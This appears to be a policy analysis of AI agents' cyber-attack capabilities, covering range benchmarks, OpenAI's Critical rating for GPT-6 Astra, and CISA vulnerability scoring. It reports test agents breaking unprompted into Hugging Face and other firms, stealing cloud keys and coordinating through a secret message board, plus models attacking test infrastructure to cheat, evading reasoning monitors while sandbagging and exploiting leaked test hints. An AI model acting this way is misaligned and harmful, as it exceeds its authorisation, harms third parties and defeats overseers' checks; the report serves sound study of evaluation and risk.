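|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 16.1% (28.2%) | 31.7% (43.9%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Code | 14.5% (26.4%) | 15.0% (22.0%) |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | Qwen Code | 12.4% (20.9%) | 13.0% (19.5%) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Claude Code | 8.2% (18.2%) | 12.2% (19.5%) |
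| GLM-5.1 | Claude Code | 8.2% (15.5%) | 11.4% (19.5%) |
| Kimi-2.6 | Kimi Code | 3.0% (8.2%) | 5.7% (12.2%) |

The network percentages appear to be based on machines rather than whole networks. GPT-5.5's 31.7% equals 13 out of 41, and the paper lists 43 machines on the attack paths. The same model completed all of The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, so AgentCyberRange is evidently harder in some respects. The decoys, the defences and the two-hour limit probably all contribute, but nobody has varied them separately. The results for Opus 4.7 exclude 12 runs that it refused on safety grounds.

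The researchers also tested the agents with hints about which pages of the web applications were vulnerable and to what type of attack. These hints raised GPT-5.5's score from 16.1% to 33.0%. As in the earlier tests, finding the flaw was a large part of the difficulty. Without hints, GPT-5.5 found 35% of the flaws two interactions from the start page and 11% of those six interactions away.

Giving the models a map of the network helped several of them only a little. Specific hints, such as CVE identifiers and the places where passwords had leaked, raised GPT-5.5's score to 46.3%, but even with these hints it took over fewer than half of the machines. A high score on a test that starts from a CVE record can't be read as an agent's chance of taking over a network that contains that CVE.

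The failures suggest why. Agents spent many steps on decoys that an experienced intruder would have abandoned. In one network, the route led through a wiki that held the password to the company's source code. Agents took control of the wiki's server but did not search it properly, so they never found the password. PentestGPT-V2, an agent designed for this kind of work, failed at the same point.

Agents coped better with antivirus software. When it deleted a malicious file, they altered the file and regained access. But they repeatedly set off honeypots and left warnings in the logs, so an attentive security team would have had many chances to notice them.

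### GPT-6 Astra

As of 25 November 2026, AISI's blog listed no range result for GPT-6 Astra. Its 28 September post on the model is about how often Astra carries out unrequested attacks in simulations, which does not show how far Astra would get on The Last Ones.

The nearest substitute is Irregular's set of ten multi-stage scenarios. Astra's average success rate was 59%, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and Astra completed nine of the ten at least once. On Irregular's smaller tasks in evading defences, however, Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%. These results, from only a handful of tasks, suggest that Astra is much better than Sol at carrying out an attack but not noticeably better at evasion.

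OpenAI nevertheless rates Astra as "Critical" for cybersecurity, its highest level. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a model qualifies for that rating if it can either write zero-day exploits for many hardened critical systems without human help or, given only a general goal, plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish. The card's summary of Astra and most of its evidence concern exploit writing.

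In OpenAI's laboratory, Astra defeated a hardened target. It broke out of a browser's sandbox after 29 hours on a version that lacked some protections, and after 12 more hours on the official release. In Irregular's tests, however, it failed against fully hardened targets, perhaps because its resources differed. OpenAI let it use the web and up to 64 helper agents, while Irregular's tests had no public internet access. Both results concern single targets, so neither replaces a test on a defended network.

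### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on *ExploitGym* broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to do this, and OpenAI said they were acting "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem" (Fortune, 2026). The models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, which carried out most of the break-in. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents.

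The agents completed these parts of an attack without human direction:

| Part of the attack | What the agents did |
|---|---|
| Choosing a target | Settled on Hugging Face, which no evaluator had assigned |
| Delivery | Put harmful content into a dataset that Hugging Face's systems would process |
| Exploitation | Ran their own code on a machine that processes datasets |
| Gaining more control | Extended their access from that process to the underlying machine |
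| Collecting credentials | Stole keys to cloud services |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the agents also got into the systems of others, including a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs. OpenAI's incident report adds that the agents exploited a previously unknown vulnerability before they reached Hugging Face.

The Last Ones starts agents inside the network, and AgentCyberRange gives them an entry point. At Hugging Face, the agents got in from outside, through a channel that has to stay open for users, like Larkpost's upload page. Nobody had set up the weaknesses there to make an attack possible. The attack is the strongest evidence so far that agents can carry out all four steps of the Automatable question, but one target isn't enough to show that they do so reliably.

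The attack also lasted much longer than a range allows. AgentCyberRange stops an agent after 500 steps. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, or nearly three a minute for four and a half days. The reconstruction includes only the actions the company could recover.

Many agents took part in the Hugging Face attack, whereas the range scores above come from one agent system at a time. OpenAI commissioned an outside analysis from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the safety group Redwood Research. Their 91-page report focuses on how the agents used a secret message board to carry out the attack together, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI asked them to examine only the events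 of 7 to 13 July, so the report doesn't independently check anything earlier. In its own tests, RAND saw a simpler form of joint attack, which a range can't show if it resets after every run. One model saved time and money by building on a system that a different model had already broken into.

It is harder to say how the agents would fare against good defenders. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told Fortune that the agent behaved somewhat cautiously and mapped out what it could do. That sounds unlike the agents that kept setting off honeypots in AgentCyberRange. Some of the agent's code was also encrypted, and Hugging Face had to use AI models to decipher it. Hugging Face had already revoked the credentials when OpenAI got in touch to request this, as Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, but by then the agents had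 been inside its systems for days.

The incident's success rate is also unknown. AISI can report 3 completions in 10 attempts, but nobody has published how many other organisations the agents in the incident tried and failed to enter, or how much computing the attack used. An attacker who repeated it with the same models might succeed often or almost never. AISI later disclosed a similar case, in which agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during one of its routine cyber tests.

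## Reading a test result as a forecast

A verified break-in proves that an AI agent can carry out the attack under the conditions of the test, while a failure proves only that this model, with this scaffold and budget, did not succeed in these attempts. In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reports that K3 failed to run its own code through any of the 41 V8 flaws in *ExploitBench*. However, K3 took over the whole simulated network in one of its ten attempts at The Last Ones, so the *ExploitBench* result alone could have led a reader to underestimate the danger K3 posed to a company network.

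The two results are compatible because the designers of The Last Ones deliberately built a route through the network, and following it presumably takes less skill than writing a V8 exploit. One completion is enough to prove that K3 can get through the network, but it is weak evidence of how often K3 would succeed.

The test conditions also limit what a success proves. In a test by Irregular, GPT-6 Astra found a previously unknown flaw in a common browser's JavaScript engine and used it to run code. Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, so a real attacker would have needed a second exploit to escape it.

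### What lowers a score

Elicitation is the effort evaluators put into drawing out a model's full ability. GPT-5.5, for example, managed to run its own code through a V8 flaw only when Lee and Brumley replaced their simple scaffold with Codex. In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for dangerous capabilities, OpenAI tells testers to approximate what an attacker could get out of the model. They should use the highest settings, the best available scaffold and a version of the model that hardly ever refuses. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound, because somebody may build a better scaffold later.

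A small token budget has a similar effect. AISI allows each model 2.5 million tokens per task on its "narrow" cyber suite, a set of self-contained tasks in finding and exploiting weaknesses. Under that limit, GPT-5.5 always solved five of the six longest tasks. When AISI removed the limit, it solved the sixth on every attempt too.

The clearest figures on refusals come from biology. On a test of 60 multiple-choice questions about laboratory work, Astra scored 63.33%, below the 80% that OpenAI uses as a warning level. When OpenAI counted every refusal and evasive answer as correct, the score rose to 90%. If Astra was asked each question once, it got 38 right, got 6 wrong and avoided 16. Without those 16, its score would be 38 of 44, or 86%. Both adjusted scores are above the warning level, so an evaluator who marked refusals as wrong would have mistakenly concluded that Astra was below it.

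A model that recognises a test might also fail on purpose, which evaluators call sandbagging. OpenAI found that Astra could do this without alerting the monitors that read its written reasoning, but OpenAI had pushed the model to evade them. The finding therefore concerns what Astra can do when told to, and OpenAI gives no figure for any effect on Astra's cyber scores. The *Preparedness Framework* requires evaluators either to overcome sandbagging or to use a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability.

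### What raises a score

A model can do well on old flaws because it remembers them from its training data. OpenAI reports that in one *ExploitBench* task, Astra recalled a flaw other than the assigned one and used it to run code. Astra scored 100% on the benchmark, so this run apparently earned full credit, and OpenAI warns that the result may be inflated.

Hints can reach a model by accident. In one of OpenAI's protein tests, the model had to pick which of five candidate molecules would bind to a target, without being told how many would. Some trial versions of the model worked out that the answer was always one, because a variable in the test software had "single_true" in its name. Deliberate hints doubled GPT-5.5's score on the web part of *AgentCyberRange*.

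There seems to be no direct measurement of how much the absence of defenders affects a test, because nobody has published results for the same range with and without a security team. The closest evidence is from *ExploitGym*, where turning on software defences cut Mythos Preview's successes from 157 to 45. A human team could have a larger or smaller effect.

Agents can also cheat on tests. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI turned the hardest *ExploitGym* tasks into traps to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems when it could not solve the task. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests and Astra never did. These figures measure how often the models tried to cheat, not how much cheating would have raised their scores. OpenAI later cautioned that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable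 in other settings.

Measures against cheating can make scores harder to compare. To test Astra, OpenAI used a revised *ExploitGym* that keeps agents offline throughout. The revised version has 869 tasks, whereas Wang and colleagues used 898, and OpenAI limited tokens instead of time.

A test score can overstate or understate a model's ability, so it is not automatically a lower bound, although OpenAI describes its evaluations that way. A verified attack on a current product does establish a lower bound, but a percentage score on old flaws that the model may remember does not.

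### What ten attempts can show

Suppose an agent fails ten times out of ten. If its true chance of success per attempt is p, the probability of ten failures in a row is (1 − p)¹⁰. The largest p for which that probability is still 5% is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26.

Ten failures in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 26%, using a one-sided 95% bound. If all n attempts fail, the bound is roughly 3/n for larger n. It takes 59 failures in a row to bring it down to 5%, and 299 to bring it down to 1%. A full-length run of The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, so 59 runs would cost about $5,000 and 299 about $25,000.

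The same calculation applies to failures on a set of different tasks, if those tasks are a fair sample of the ones that matter. Kimi K3's 0 of 41 on *ExploitBench* is compatible with a success rate of up to 7%. Astra solved none of the seven challenges rated "Elite" in Irregular's *FrontierCyber* suite, which is compatible with a success rate of up to 35%.

Three successes in ten attempts are consistent with almost any success rate between 7% and 65%. That range comes from an exact method, which is usually more cautious than the common approximation behind the 11% to 60% given earlier for The Last Ones. With either method, ten attempts are too few to distinguish an agent that succeeds one time in eight from one that succeeds more than half the time.

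A low success rate can still be dangerous. An agent with a 5% chance per attempt would fail all ten attempts in about 60% of such tests, so the evaluators would probably report a zero. An attacker who ran the same agent 50 times would have a probability of at least one success of

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92,

provided that the attempts are independent.

### When attempts are not independent

Attempts on the same target are often not independent, because the agent may never be able to break into that target. The table shows three ways an agent could average a 5% success rate per attempt across 100 servers. All three look the same after one attempt on each server.

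| The agent's chance per attempt | Servers taken after 1 attempt each | Servers taken after 50 attempts each |
|---|---|---|
| 5% on every server | 5 | 92 |
| 50% on ten servers, zero on the rest | 5 | 10 |
| 100% on five servers, zero on the rest | 5 | 5 |

Measured results can be closer to the lower rows. On CVE-Bench, for example, Kimi-K2.5 gained far less from sixteen attempts than you would expect from the top row.

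Attempts on live systems also affect one another. A failed attempt may crash the server or alert its owner, making the next attempt less likely to succeed. An agent that analyzes its failures, like the one Fan and colleagues built, may instead be more likely to succeed after a failed attempt.

Ten runs of The Last Ones all use the same network, so the range of 7% to 65% describes an agent's chance of success on that network. As evidence about company networks in general, the ten runs are closer to a sample of one.

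This matters for the word "reliably" in the Automatable question. If an agent writes an exploit on a private copy of Larkpost, its failures cost the attacker only money. An agent with a 5% success rate may need dozens of attempts, but the finished exploit could then work on every server, so the 5% doesn't measure the exploit's reliability. If the agent instead must work out the attack anew on each law firm's server, its success rate on live servers determines how many firms it gets into. The analyst would then need to know which row of the table applies, and can't tell that from a single average.

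### How forecasts from trends have done

AISI forecasts progress with time horizons. It estimates how long each task in its narrow suite would take a human expert, then calculates the length of task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 the horizon was 16 minutes. If horizons double every d months, a horizon of H₀ today becomes

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

after t months. In November 2025, AISI put d at 8 months, which means growth by a factor of 2.8 in a year. In February 2026 it revised d to 4.7 months, or a factor of 5.9. By May it had tested Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and both were well above either trend.

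AISI had checked the February estimate by leaving out one model at a time, and the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The estimate therefore did not depend on any single earlier model, but the check could not test whether the next models would follow the same curve, and they did not. Two forecasts are a small sample, but both missed in the same direction, and a government that had relied on either would have prepared too slowly.

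AISI says it is unclear whether the two models were an exception or the start of a faster trend. It can hardly settle the question with its suite, because the longest task takes an expert 12 hours, only six take eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI also timed human experts on only a little over a third of the tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

Other estimates are similar. For software engineering, a broader skill, AISI calculates from METR's data that the doubling time since late 2024 was 4.2 months, or 4 with Mythos Preview included. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, applied METR's method to hacking tasks with the help of ten security professionals. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since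 2024. Doubling every 4.2 months instead of every 5.7 means growth by a factor of 7.2 in a year instead of 4.3.

Few expert forecasts that give a date have reached that date. In May 2026, Anthropic staff predicted that models at Mythos Preview's level would be widely available in 6 to 12 months, which meant November at the earliest. On 3 September, OpenAI released Astra, which scores higher than Mythos Preview on both exploit-writing tests. If Astra counts as widely available, such models arrived earlier than predicted, but ordinary users get a version with safeguards against writing exploits.

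In the summer, the prediction was still unresolved for open-weight models, which anyone can download. Kimi K3 could not exploit any of the 41 V8 flaws to run code, while Mythos Preview did so with 18. But the lag seems to be shrinking. AISI found that open-weight models' lag on cyber tasks was shorter than the 6 to 10 months it had measured for models released between January and September 2025.

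### OpenAI's thresholds

Developers have to decide before release what to do about a model that may be dangerous. OpenAI sets two levels for cyber capability. Each level has two conditions, and a model reaches the level by meeting either one.

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | Automates whole cyber operations against "reasonably hardened" targets | Devises and carries out new attack strategies against hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal |
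| Vulnerabilities | Automates the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities | Finds zero-days and writes working exploits of all severity levels for many hardened critical systems, without human help |
| Consequence | Safeguards before release and security controls during development | Safeguards during development as well, and a halt to development until OpenAI has specified them |

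OpenAI does not define "many" or "hardened" with numbers. It has also described High in terms close to those it uses for Critical. In OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience*, High includes models that can develop "working zero-day remote exploits against well-defended systems". A Critical model differs from these mainly in the number of systems it can exploit and in needing no human help.

The decision begins with automated tests, for which OpenAI sets warning levels in advance. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of OpenAI leaders. The group can ask experts for deeper study. It then makes a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence and recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the process.

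Scores on OpenAI's hacking exercises rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November. Before the end of the year, OpenAI began planning as though each new model could reach High. It first treated a model as High in February 2026.

### The Astra decision

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the Critical threshold, a conclusion it had come to the night before. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and began monitoring everything Astra did as an agent. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, refers to preliminary evidence that Astra "may meet" the threshold. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that Astra did meet it, and released the model two days later.

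OpenAI based the decision on Astra's perfect score on *ExploitBench*, its results on 20 newer V8 flaws, and two long trials against hardened products. In one trial, described earlier, Astra escaped a browser's sandbox. In the other, it found previously unknown flaws in an operating system and within 12 hours had an exploit that gave an ordinary account full control of the system. OpenAI's experts supervised both trials for safety but gave the model no ideas.

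Sandbox Bench, another of OpenAI's internal tests, has 22 challenges modelled on software that the company uses in its own systems. All but one of the flaws are zero-days. OpenAI reports that Astra solved 10 of the challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved one.

The outside evidence comes from Irregular's *FrontierCyber* suite, which uses goals set on current software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra achieved 86 of 226 goals, and Sol achieved 34.

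| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Sol did slightly better on the Hard challenges than on the Easy ones, so the predicted difficulty is only a rough guide to how hard the challenges are for models. One of Astra's successful exploits let an attacker on the network run commands on the server of a widely used database system. The flaw was still present in the system's latest release.

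OpenAI describes successful attacks on one hardened browser and one hardened operating system. These successes should count for more than Astra's failures against fully hardened targets in Irregular's tests. They are strong public evidence of success against hardened targets, but weaker evidence of success against many of them, because OpenAI has to extrapolate from two products.

### Anthropic and the government testers

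*Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that Anthropic restricted access to Mythos because it considers the model too powerful for general release. OpenAI released Astra to the public but restricted its most advanced cyber functions, which only a small group of testers could use at first. OpenAI's approach lets more people benefit from the model, but it relies more on safeguards to prevent misuse. On OpenAI's own test of attempts to trick the model into helping with attacks, Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for Sol. An attacker who can keep trying may need only one attempt to succeed, although OpenAI has further layers of monitoring in case the model doesn't refuse.

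Withholding a model also delays wider access to its capabilities for only a limited time. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones. By the time UK AISI and CAISI reported on Kimi K3, four publicly released closed-weight models had also completed it.

CAISI, part of the US standards agency NIST, has published assessments of models that others had already released or were about to release. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates that open-weight model's cyber ability as similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which came out about four months earlier. On AISI's range The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got only as far as the older Opus 4.5. The difference is not surprising, because CAISI combines many tasks into one score, while AISI's comparison comes from that one range.

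On CAISI's combined scale, 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten, so a 50% chance would rise to about 91%. The scale can be used to compare models given different tests, but Kimi K3's position on it is uncertain because the testers had to estimate it from *ExploitBench* alone.

CAISI also oversees an interagency group that tests models before release. According to *US to evaluate upcoming models*, leading American companies agreed to submit their models, but the administration did not disclose the details of the agreements. The cyber capability section of the Astra system card reports one outside evaluation, by Irregular, and none by a government.

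### For and against designation as a precaution

The case for acting on "cannot rule out" is that the two possible mistakes have very different costs. Let p be the probability that a model has the dangerous ability, L the loss from treating it as safe when it isn't, and c the cost of restricting it needlessly. Restricting the model has the lower expected cost when pL is greater than (1 − p)c, or

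p > c / (c + L).

If failing to restrict a model with a dangerous ability would do 99 times as much harm as a needless restriction, a developer should restrict the model as soon as the probability that it has the ability exceeds 1%. A ratio of that size is plausible, because OpenAI's framework covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. A few failed attacks are seldom enough to be 99% sure that a model lacks an ability. Waiting for proof is also risky during development, as the Hugging Face break-in showed.

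Needless restrictions do cause harm, including to defenders. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI warned the safeguards may wrongly flag legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. A ChatGPT user may be able to review the flagged action and continue, but a program that uses the model through OpenAI's API will have its task stopped. This could delay a company that needs Astra to find flaws in its own software before attackers do.

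The main objection is that outsiders can't check the designation. Employees of OpenAI, which sells the model, decide the rating. A lower rating would let the company release the model with fewer safeguards, while a higher one would advertise the model's power, so its commercial interest does not clearly favour an accurate answer. In the system card, OpenAI publishes a numerical warning level for each of its current biology tests but none for its cyber tests, so readers can see that Astra scored 100% on *ExploitBench* but not what score would have counted as Critical.

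The most important evidence is the hardest to check, because OpenAI withholds the names of the browser and the operating system. It has good reason to, since people may still be running unpatched copies. But its two accounts of the operating-system attack differ. *Path to Astra* says that Astra combined multiple vulnerabilities into a chain. The system card, published two days later, says that Astra found several and used one to complete the exploit. If both describe the same trial, one account is wrong or loosely worded, and nobody outside OpenAI can tell which.

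It is similarly hard to check whether OpenAI followed its own rules. The 2025 framework calls for a halt to development until the company has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, and OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model got that far. *Path to Astra* describes many new safeguards and a two-week pause in some training, but mentions no new version of the framework. OpenAI restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place. OpenAI again judges for itself whether those requirements meet the Critical standard.

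The framework also lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would have to rigorously confirm that this had happened, announce the adjustment, judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the competitor. An outsider could check the announcement but would have to rely on OpenAI for much of the rest.

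Some of the secrecy could be temporary. OpenAI has reported the flaws to the software's maintainers. Once users have installed the patches, the company could name the products and let independent experts examine the records of both trials. Government testers could examine the records sooner, in confidence, and publish only whether they agree with the rating.

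## Rescoring vulnerabilities when AI agents do the manual steps

Suppose the Larkpost analyst answered "no" to Automatable because a skilled person had to adapt the exploit to each law firm's server, and because ASLR made it crash the program more often than it worked. AI agents can now do some of that adapting, and the best have written exploits that work despite ASLR, so the analyst may have to change the answer. If the analyst had answered "no" because firms keep Larkpost on internal networks, or because firewalls block the uploads, better agents would be a much weaker reason to change it.

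### Servers that a scan cannot find

CERT/CC allows a vulnerability to be scored "no" for automatable if attackers cannot search for the vulnerable component on the network. AI agents change little here because simple scanners already automate the search. Scanners can't find an internal server because they lack access to its network, and a more capable program would lack that access too.

Agents are more useful once an attacker is inside the network. Mythos Preview took over AISI's entire simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts, which required finding machines that an outsider could not see. But AISI gave it access to the network at the start. CERT/CC's rule on chains requires another automatable flaw that leads to the internal system, so an agent's skill at exploring networks isn't enough to satisfy it.

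The rule covers only chains of vulnerabilities. The agents that broke into Hugging Face also stole keys to cloud services, and a stolen key can give access to an internal system without a second vulnerability. An analyst could argue that agents that reliably steal and reuse credentials automate reconnaissance just as well, but the guidance doesn't settle this.

### Attacks that need a person for each target

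Agents most directly affect the second reason in CERT/CC's list, that weaponization may need human direction for each target. *U.S. CISA adds ownCloud, Linux Kernel, and JFrog Artifactory flaws* (Paganini, 2026) describes an incident on 19 July in which agents running inside an OpenAI environment worked out that their machine ran a flawed version of Linux. They looked up a published exploit, adapted it to that machine without human direction, and then took full control. CrowdStrike's doubts about the PHP flaws of October 2026 were about this kind of adaptation.

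The incident shows that agents can adapt an exploit to one machine. How often they would succeed across thousands is unknown, because there seems to be no published test that gives an agent one flaw on many differently configured servers. CVE-Bench has one working copy of each application, and *ExploitGym* puts each flaw in one prepared target. A direct test would put the same vulnerable Larkpost on 50 servers with different versions and settings, and count how many the agent takes over unattended. If it took over 45 of them, human direction would no longer be a good reason for a "no" score. If it took over only the five closest to the default settings, that reason would still hold for most firms.

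Adapting the exploit to each target could also be expensive. GPT-5.5 cost about $35 per task in *ExploitGym*. At that price, one attempt on each of the 20,000 law firms would cost $700,000. The attack would still count as automatable, because that depends only on whether automation is possible.

### Channels that firewalls block

An agent can't do much about a firewall that drops the traffic an exploit depends on. No model got past a firewall in PACEbench, the test by Liu, Huang and colleagues, but only three tasks had one and the models date from 2025. The agents at Hugging Face got in through a channel that was already open, using a dataset that the company's systems had to accept and process.

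Software that looks for open channels greatly helps an attacker who wants to break into a company by any route. The analyst, however, is assessing a single flaw, and the flaw largely determines the channel. If an exploit for Larkpost has to arrive on a port that most firms block, an agent may find another way in, but probably through another flaw, so the Automatable answer for the Larkpost flaw would stay the same.

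### Exploits that fail too often

The remaining reason to answer no is that default mitigations such as ASLR make exploitation unreliable. The strongest evidence against relying on this reason comes from *ExploitBench*, where Mythos Preview ran its own code by exploiting 18 of 41 V8 flaws with the mitigations on, and each exploit had to work in all three attempts. An analyst can therefore no longer assume that ASLR prevents reliable exploitation of a memory error.

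Three successes are a small sample, though. By the one-sided 95% standard used earlier for runs of failures, an exploit that works three times out of three could have a true success rate as low as 37%. Even that rate would mean about 7,400 break-ins across 20,000 firms. The rate on live servers might also be lower than in the test, since the exploits ran against a single build of each vulnerable version.

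Mitigations still stop many attacks. In *ExploitGym*, they cut Mythos Preview's successes by more than two thirds, even though the model could restart the target after every crash. Reliable V8 exploits don't make V8 flaws automatable, because attackers can't scan the internet for browsers.

It is not entirely clear how much reliability matters for the federal deadlines, because CISA and CERT/CC word the test differently. In the directive's background section, CISA asks whether an adversary is "able to automate all the steps necessary to exploit the vulnerability", leaving out the word "reliably", which CERT/CC's decision table for the same directive keeps. An agency that assesses a flaw itself could follow either wording. Under CISA's wording, an exploit that a machine can run but that usually fails might count as automatable.

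### An agent's run as evidence

SSVC's existing rules can account for agents. CERT/CC accepts code that demonstrably automates all four steps as sufficient for a yes, and an agent with its scaffold is code. If an agent could reliably find Larkpost servers, prepare the upload, deliver it and run commands, the analyst would have to answer yes.

Since a convincing sketch is also enough, the analyst could write one in which an agent does the difficult part. But a line such as "the agent adapts the exploit to the server" is convincing only if tests show that agents can adapt exploits in that way.

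A success on a benchmark usually falls well short of showing that an agent can carry out all four steps. The evaluator supplies the target's address, which removes reconnaissance, and the agent can normally connect to the target directly, which makes delivery easy. Success on one prepared server also doesn't show that the agent would succeed on servers set up differently. A success on CVE-Bench is good evidence that an agent can exploit the flaw on one server, but the analyst still has to argue that it could find and reach targets itself and exploit the flaw on servers with other setups.

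The analyst should also check which flaw the agent used. In *ExploitGym*, agents often captured the flag through a flaw other than the assigned one. If an agent broke into a Larkpost server through its login page, the run would provide no evidence about the file-name flaw.

### If every flaw were automatable

If agents eventually removed all four reasons and every answer became yes, the directive's sixteen rows would shrink to these eight combinations, which follow from CERT/CC's table.

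| In KEV | Publicly exposed | Partial impact | Total impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 60 days | 60 days |
| No | Yes | 14 days | 3 days |
| Yes | No | 14 days | 3 days and forensic triage |
| Yes | Yes | 3 days | 3 days and forensic triage |

Each outcome appears twice, and "next upgrade" is no longer one of them. CyberScoop reported that 60% of vulnerabilities at the large agency CISA analysed could wait for the next upgrade. All of these would now have a 60-day deadline. At that rate, a hypothetical agency with 500,000 instances of vulnerabilities would have 300,000 more to fix by a deadline. The share with a three-day deadline would also grow from 1% to at most 40%, but CISA has not published enough detail to calculate the exact figure.

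Losing the deferrals would defeat much of the directive's purpose, which is to free up effort for urgent flaws. The Automatable column would also stop helping anyone choose. If q is the share of flaws marked yes, the chance that two flaws picked at random have different answers is

2q(1 − q).

The chance that two randomly picked flaws have different answers in the column is 32% when a fifth of flaws are marked yes, about 10% when 95% are, and zero when all are. The column therefore becomes less useful well before every answer is the same.

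Real answers are unlikely to go that far, because agents leave many barriers to access in place. It is hard to say how many answers would change, because the CVE records contain CISA's yes or no without the reason. Nobody outside CISA can count how many depend on human direction or unreliable exploits. FedRAMP's "Assume It's Automatable" rule already puts cloud providers near the limiting case, though they can avoid the assumption for a particular flaw by presenting evidence.

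### The flaws that OpenAI's agents used

Past attacks offer a rough check on CISA's answers. On 27 August 2026, the day after OpenAI published its report on the Hugging Face incident, CISA added three flaws to KEV. One is the Linux flaw that agents exploited on 19 July. Another is in Artifactory, JFrog's program for storing software packages. OpenAI had said that its models found and exploited a zero-day in Artifactory, and Knox Systems' *CVE-2026-66384* (2026) lists OpenAI's incident report as a reference for this flaw. The third is in the file-sharing program ownCloud, and no source connects it with the agents.

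Hayes (2026) states in *CISA Adds Linux Kernel + JFrog Artifactory CVEs to KEV* that agents used both flaws, and calls the listings the first federal acknowledgment that AI agents have become a main driver of exploitation. The KEV entry for the Linux flaw, as reproduced in CIRCL's *CVE-2026-53362 (GCVE-0-2026-53362)* (2026), doesn't support the second claim because it doesn't mention AI or OpenAI. The timing and the references make a connection likely, but the only reason CISA gives in the entry is exploitation.

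SOCRadar's *CVE-2026-66384* lists CISA's answers for the Artifactory flaw. The last two rows below show how answering yes would change the deadlines now that both flaws are in KEV.

| | Linux kernel, CVE-2026-53362 | Artifactory, CVE-2026-66384 |
|---|---|---|
| CVE published | 4 July | 12 August |
| CISA's Automatable answer | No | No |
| Technical impact | Total | Partial |
| Due date in KEV | 30 August, with forensic triage | 10 September |
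| Exposed machine, no → yes | 3 days and triage either way | 14 days → 3 days |
| Internal machine, no → yes | 14 days → 3 days and triage | 14 days either way |

Neither record lets us compare the answer before and after the listing. CISA dated its answer for the Linux flaw 28 August, a few hours after the listing, and no earlier answer has turned up. For Artifactory, the data still had "none" under exploitation some six days after the listing, so CISA had probably written all three answers before it knew of any attack and had not yet revisited them.

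Both answers are still defensible. According to the Linux project's own assessment, which CIRCL reprints, packets arriving from the network never reach the faulty code, so an attacker must already be running a program on the machine. The Artifactory flaw requires a login and particular repository settings. OpenAI's agents were already running inside its environment, so they did not have to overcome the barrier that keeps outsiders away from the Linux flaw. They automated the work of adapting the exploit, which doesn't affect a "no" based on lack of access.

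A yes would not necessarily have got the Linux flaw patched in time. UW–Madison's *Cybersecurity Announcement* dates the proof of concept to 4 July, 15 days before the agents' attack. If the directive's table had applied and an agency had recorded the flaw on 4 July, it could have left an internal machine unpatched until the next upgrade with a no, or until 2 September with a yes. Either would have been too late. For an exposed machine, the deadline would have been 18 July with a no and 7 July with a yes, both before the attack.

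EPSS gave no warning either. On 30 November, the Linux flaw's score was 0.4%, lower than the scores of about three quarters of CVEs, although CISA had listed it as exploited three months earlier. A low score is unsurprising because EPSS does not use past attacks as an input.

Two cases are too few to show whether agents favour flaws marked no. Tenable found that 61% of the actively exploited flaws in CISA's data are marked no, so two exploited flaws picked at random would both be marked no about 37% of the time. If 80% of the flaws agents exploited were marked no, a researcher would need a sample of about 46 agent-exploited flaws for an 80% chance of detecting the difference from 61% at the usual 5% significance level. The two cases are also unrepresentative, because agents that start inside a company have more use for flaws that outsiders can't reach.

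Two other records, MITRE's *CVE-2026-65921* (2026) and *CVE-2026-66014* (2026), don't enlarge the sample. CISA answered no for both on 27 July but recorded no exploitation of either. The records credit OpenAI employees with finding the flaws, which doesn't establish that an agent attacked anyone.

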